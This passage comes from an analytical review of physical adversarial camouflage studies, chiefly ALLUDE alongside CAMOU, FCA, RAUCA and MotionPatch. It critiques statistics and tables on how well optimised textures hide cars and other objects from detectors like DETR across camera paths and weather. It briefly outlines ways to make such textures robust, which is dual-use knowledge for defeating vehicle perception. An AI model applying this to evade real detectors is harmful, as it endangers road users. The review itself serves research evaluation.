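L is the probability the model gives to the observed results, and L₀ is the probability under a model that gives every attack the same chance. Removing the object from the model lowered R² by 22 percentage points, and removing the camera path lowered it by 10. Weather accounted for 4 points, the optimisation method for 2 and the detector for less than 1, and none of these three effects was statistically significant.

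The model has 26 adjustable terms for 86 results, so the percentages are rough. The object's p-value of 0.002 would meet the stricter limit of 0.01 that is usual when testing five factors at once, but the path's p-value of 0.020 would not.

The attack's success varied widely by object. It succeeded on all 8 scored traffic lights and 8 of 10 buses, but on only 1 of 10 pedestrians and none of 10 fire hydrants. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants mostly by their outline, which surface colours can't change. But they group stop signs with the objects that depend on surface appearance, and the attack succeeded on only 3 of 10 of those signs. Other causes are possible because the program could alter only the pedestrian's clothes and each object appeared in just one scene.

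### Which camera paths are hard

Assuming 20 configurations per path, the published success rates match only one set of counts.

| Camera path | Movement | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static elevated | None; looks down from above | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Tight orbit | Full circle at about 5–10 m | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Wide orbit | Full circle at about 20–30 m | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Static frontal | None; faces the object at its own height | 7 of 17 | 41% |
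| Flyover | Straight line, with changing distance and tilt | 4 of 20 | 20% |

Phute and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed less often as the camera path becomes more complex, but movement alone doesn't explain how the paths rank. Attacks succeeded more often on both orbits, which circle the whole object, than from the still camera in front. Overall, attacks succeeded in 14 of 26 tests (54%) with the two still cameras and 26 of 60 (43%) with the three moving ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

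Camera height may explain part of the result for the static elevated camera. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that every vehicle camouflage it tested worked relatively well when the camera viewed the front or rear of the vehicle from about 50 degrees above the horizontal.

A less favorable explanation is that the detectors already performed poorly without the attack. By the counts above, 11 of the 14 excluded configurations used the static elevated camera. The detector missed the untouched object in more than half of that camera's tests, and some of the nine remaining objects may have been barely detectable. A still camera also tends to give all-or-nothing results, because all 48 frames show nearly the same view. On an orbit, the texture has to work from many sides to bring the score below 0.5.

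With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 94% for the static elevated camera and from 8% to 42% for the flyover. The difference between these two rates is fairly convincing, but the order of the three rates between them isn't.

### Three vehicle camouflages retested

In a second experiment, Phute and colleagues took finished textures and applied them unchanged under 13 conditions. Three came from earlier attacks designed to hide a car from a detector:

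- *CAMOU*, from 2019, trains a network to imitate both the simulator and the detector, then searches for the camouflage with the lowest predicted detection score.
- Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, cover the whole car body and optimise the texture through a differentiable renderer.
- Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, add a network that reproduces light and fog on the car, and optimise over 16 weather settings and 128 camera poses.

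The researchers put each texture on the same digital Audi and ran DETR, a transformer-based detector that the three attacks were not optimised against. They also tested a plain car, a car covered in random noise, and a texture of their own, which they optimised against DETR from the static elevated view at noon. The table gives the mAP scores. All the weather tests use the static elevated view, and all the other paths were tested in clear weather at noon.

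| Condition | Plain car | Random noise | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE's texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
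| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static frontal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

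RAUCA scored 0.00 in all nine weather tests but averaged 0.46 over the other four paths, so the attack was much weaker there. Phute and colleagues present this as a gap in earlier evaluations, but the 0.00 comes from their own choice to use a single still view. In RAUCA's original tests, Zhou and colleagues photographed a simulated car from eight directions, four heights and four distances. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, later tested the same textures on 4,320 images each, with 18 directions, ten camera angles from level to overhead, four distances and six kinds of weather.

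| Test | Detector | Plain car | Random noise | FCA | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Deformable DETR | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Lou and colleagues | Deformable DETR | 0.59 | not tested | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Phute and colleagues, four paths | DETR | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

In all three tests, RAUCA is much stronger than FCA and makes a car harder to detect, but it doesn't hide the car from every side. The absolute scores vary with the choice of views and detector, even for the plain car, so a score means little without the plain car's score for comparison.

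FCA's poor result is more surprising, because Wang and colleagues had also tested it with images every three degrees around the car, at six heights and six distances. The attack succeeded at least 69% of the time for every combination of direction and distance. But those images showed the car on a plain background, and the detector was YOLOv5, from the same family as the one FCA was optimised against.

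RAUCA also beat ALLUDE's own texture on all four other paths, although only ALLUDE's texture was optimised against DETR. The likely reason is that ALLUDE's texture was optimised from a single fixed view. *UNDREAM* reports that the optimisation substantially changes only the parts of a texture that the camera can see. Much of the Audi's surface would therefore stay close to its starting texture. On the wide orbit, ALLUDE's texture did no better than random noise.

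### Random noise in bad weather

Phute and colleagues describe their own texture and RAUCA as unaffected by weather. The random-noise control weakens that claim, because DETR also almost never detected the noise-covered car at dusk, at night, in medium and heavy rain, or in heavy fog. In those five conditions, a score of 0.00 is little evidence that optimising the pattern helped, since nearly any strange paint would have worked. Weather alone doesn't explain the failures, because DETR detected the plain car every time.

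The claim therefore depends on the other four conditions. At clear noon and in light and medium fog, DETR found the noise-covered car every time but missed the cars with RAUCA's and ALLUDE's textures. In light rain, noise lowered the score to 0.53 and the two textures lowered it to zero. This is good evidence that both textures have an effect that noise doesn't, but it comes from one car seen from one position. CAMOU was never much better than noise, and in heavy fog it was far worse.

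The noise control matters even more for the moving cameras. Averaged over the flyover and the two orbits, the car scored 0.76 when covered in noise, 0.81 with either CAMOU or FCA, and 0.83 with ALLUDE's texture. Only RAUCA, at 0.54, made the car harder to detect than noise did. In Zhou and colleagues' test on Deformable DETR, noise alone accounted for about 40% of RAUCA's effect.

Phute and colleagues report no such control for the first experiment, so some of its 40 successes may also have needed no optimisation. The experiment also doesn't establish that weather makes no difference, because each kind of weather had about ten tests and the program made a new texture for each.

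ALLUDE's results also come entirely from simulation, and photographs of model cars give conflicting evidence about how darkness affects camouflage. Lou and colleagues printed six camouflages, and all were weaker in low light than in normal light. With one of them, GCAC, the detector's score rose from 0.23 in normal light to 0.82 in low light. Zhou and colleagues found that RAUCA was stronger in the dark, with a score of 0.25 at noon and 0.14 at night. A camouflage's performance in the dark probably depends on the camera and the remaining light as well as the pattern, and a single simulated night can't represent that variation.

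### Optimising over whole paths

If a texture made for one view fails along a path, the obvious remedy is to optimise it over many paths. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this for models that interpret video. They tracked a flat surface through each clip, recording its shape in the image and which parts were hidden, and optimised one texture over all the training clips. They gave more weight to clips in which the texture looked small, whereas AdvOF gives more weight to views in which the object is large and easy to recognise.

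On new clips, the texture made 41% of the correct predictions about what a person would do next wrong, along with 26% of the correct descriptions of what the person was doing. Ordinary EOT over the same paths reached 36% and 20%, so most of the effect was possible without the new method. Black and random textures reached only 2% to 6%, so the optimised colours clearly matter here. ALLUDE's tests along moving paths show this only for RAUCA.

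The object's movement can matter as much as the camera's. *MotionPatch* (2026) optimises a patch for pedestrians who walk, run and hop through reconstructed driving scenes. Its average success rate in digital tests was 73%, and leaving the movement out of the optimisation lowered the rate by 25 percentage points.
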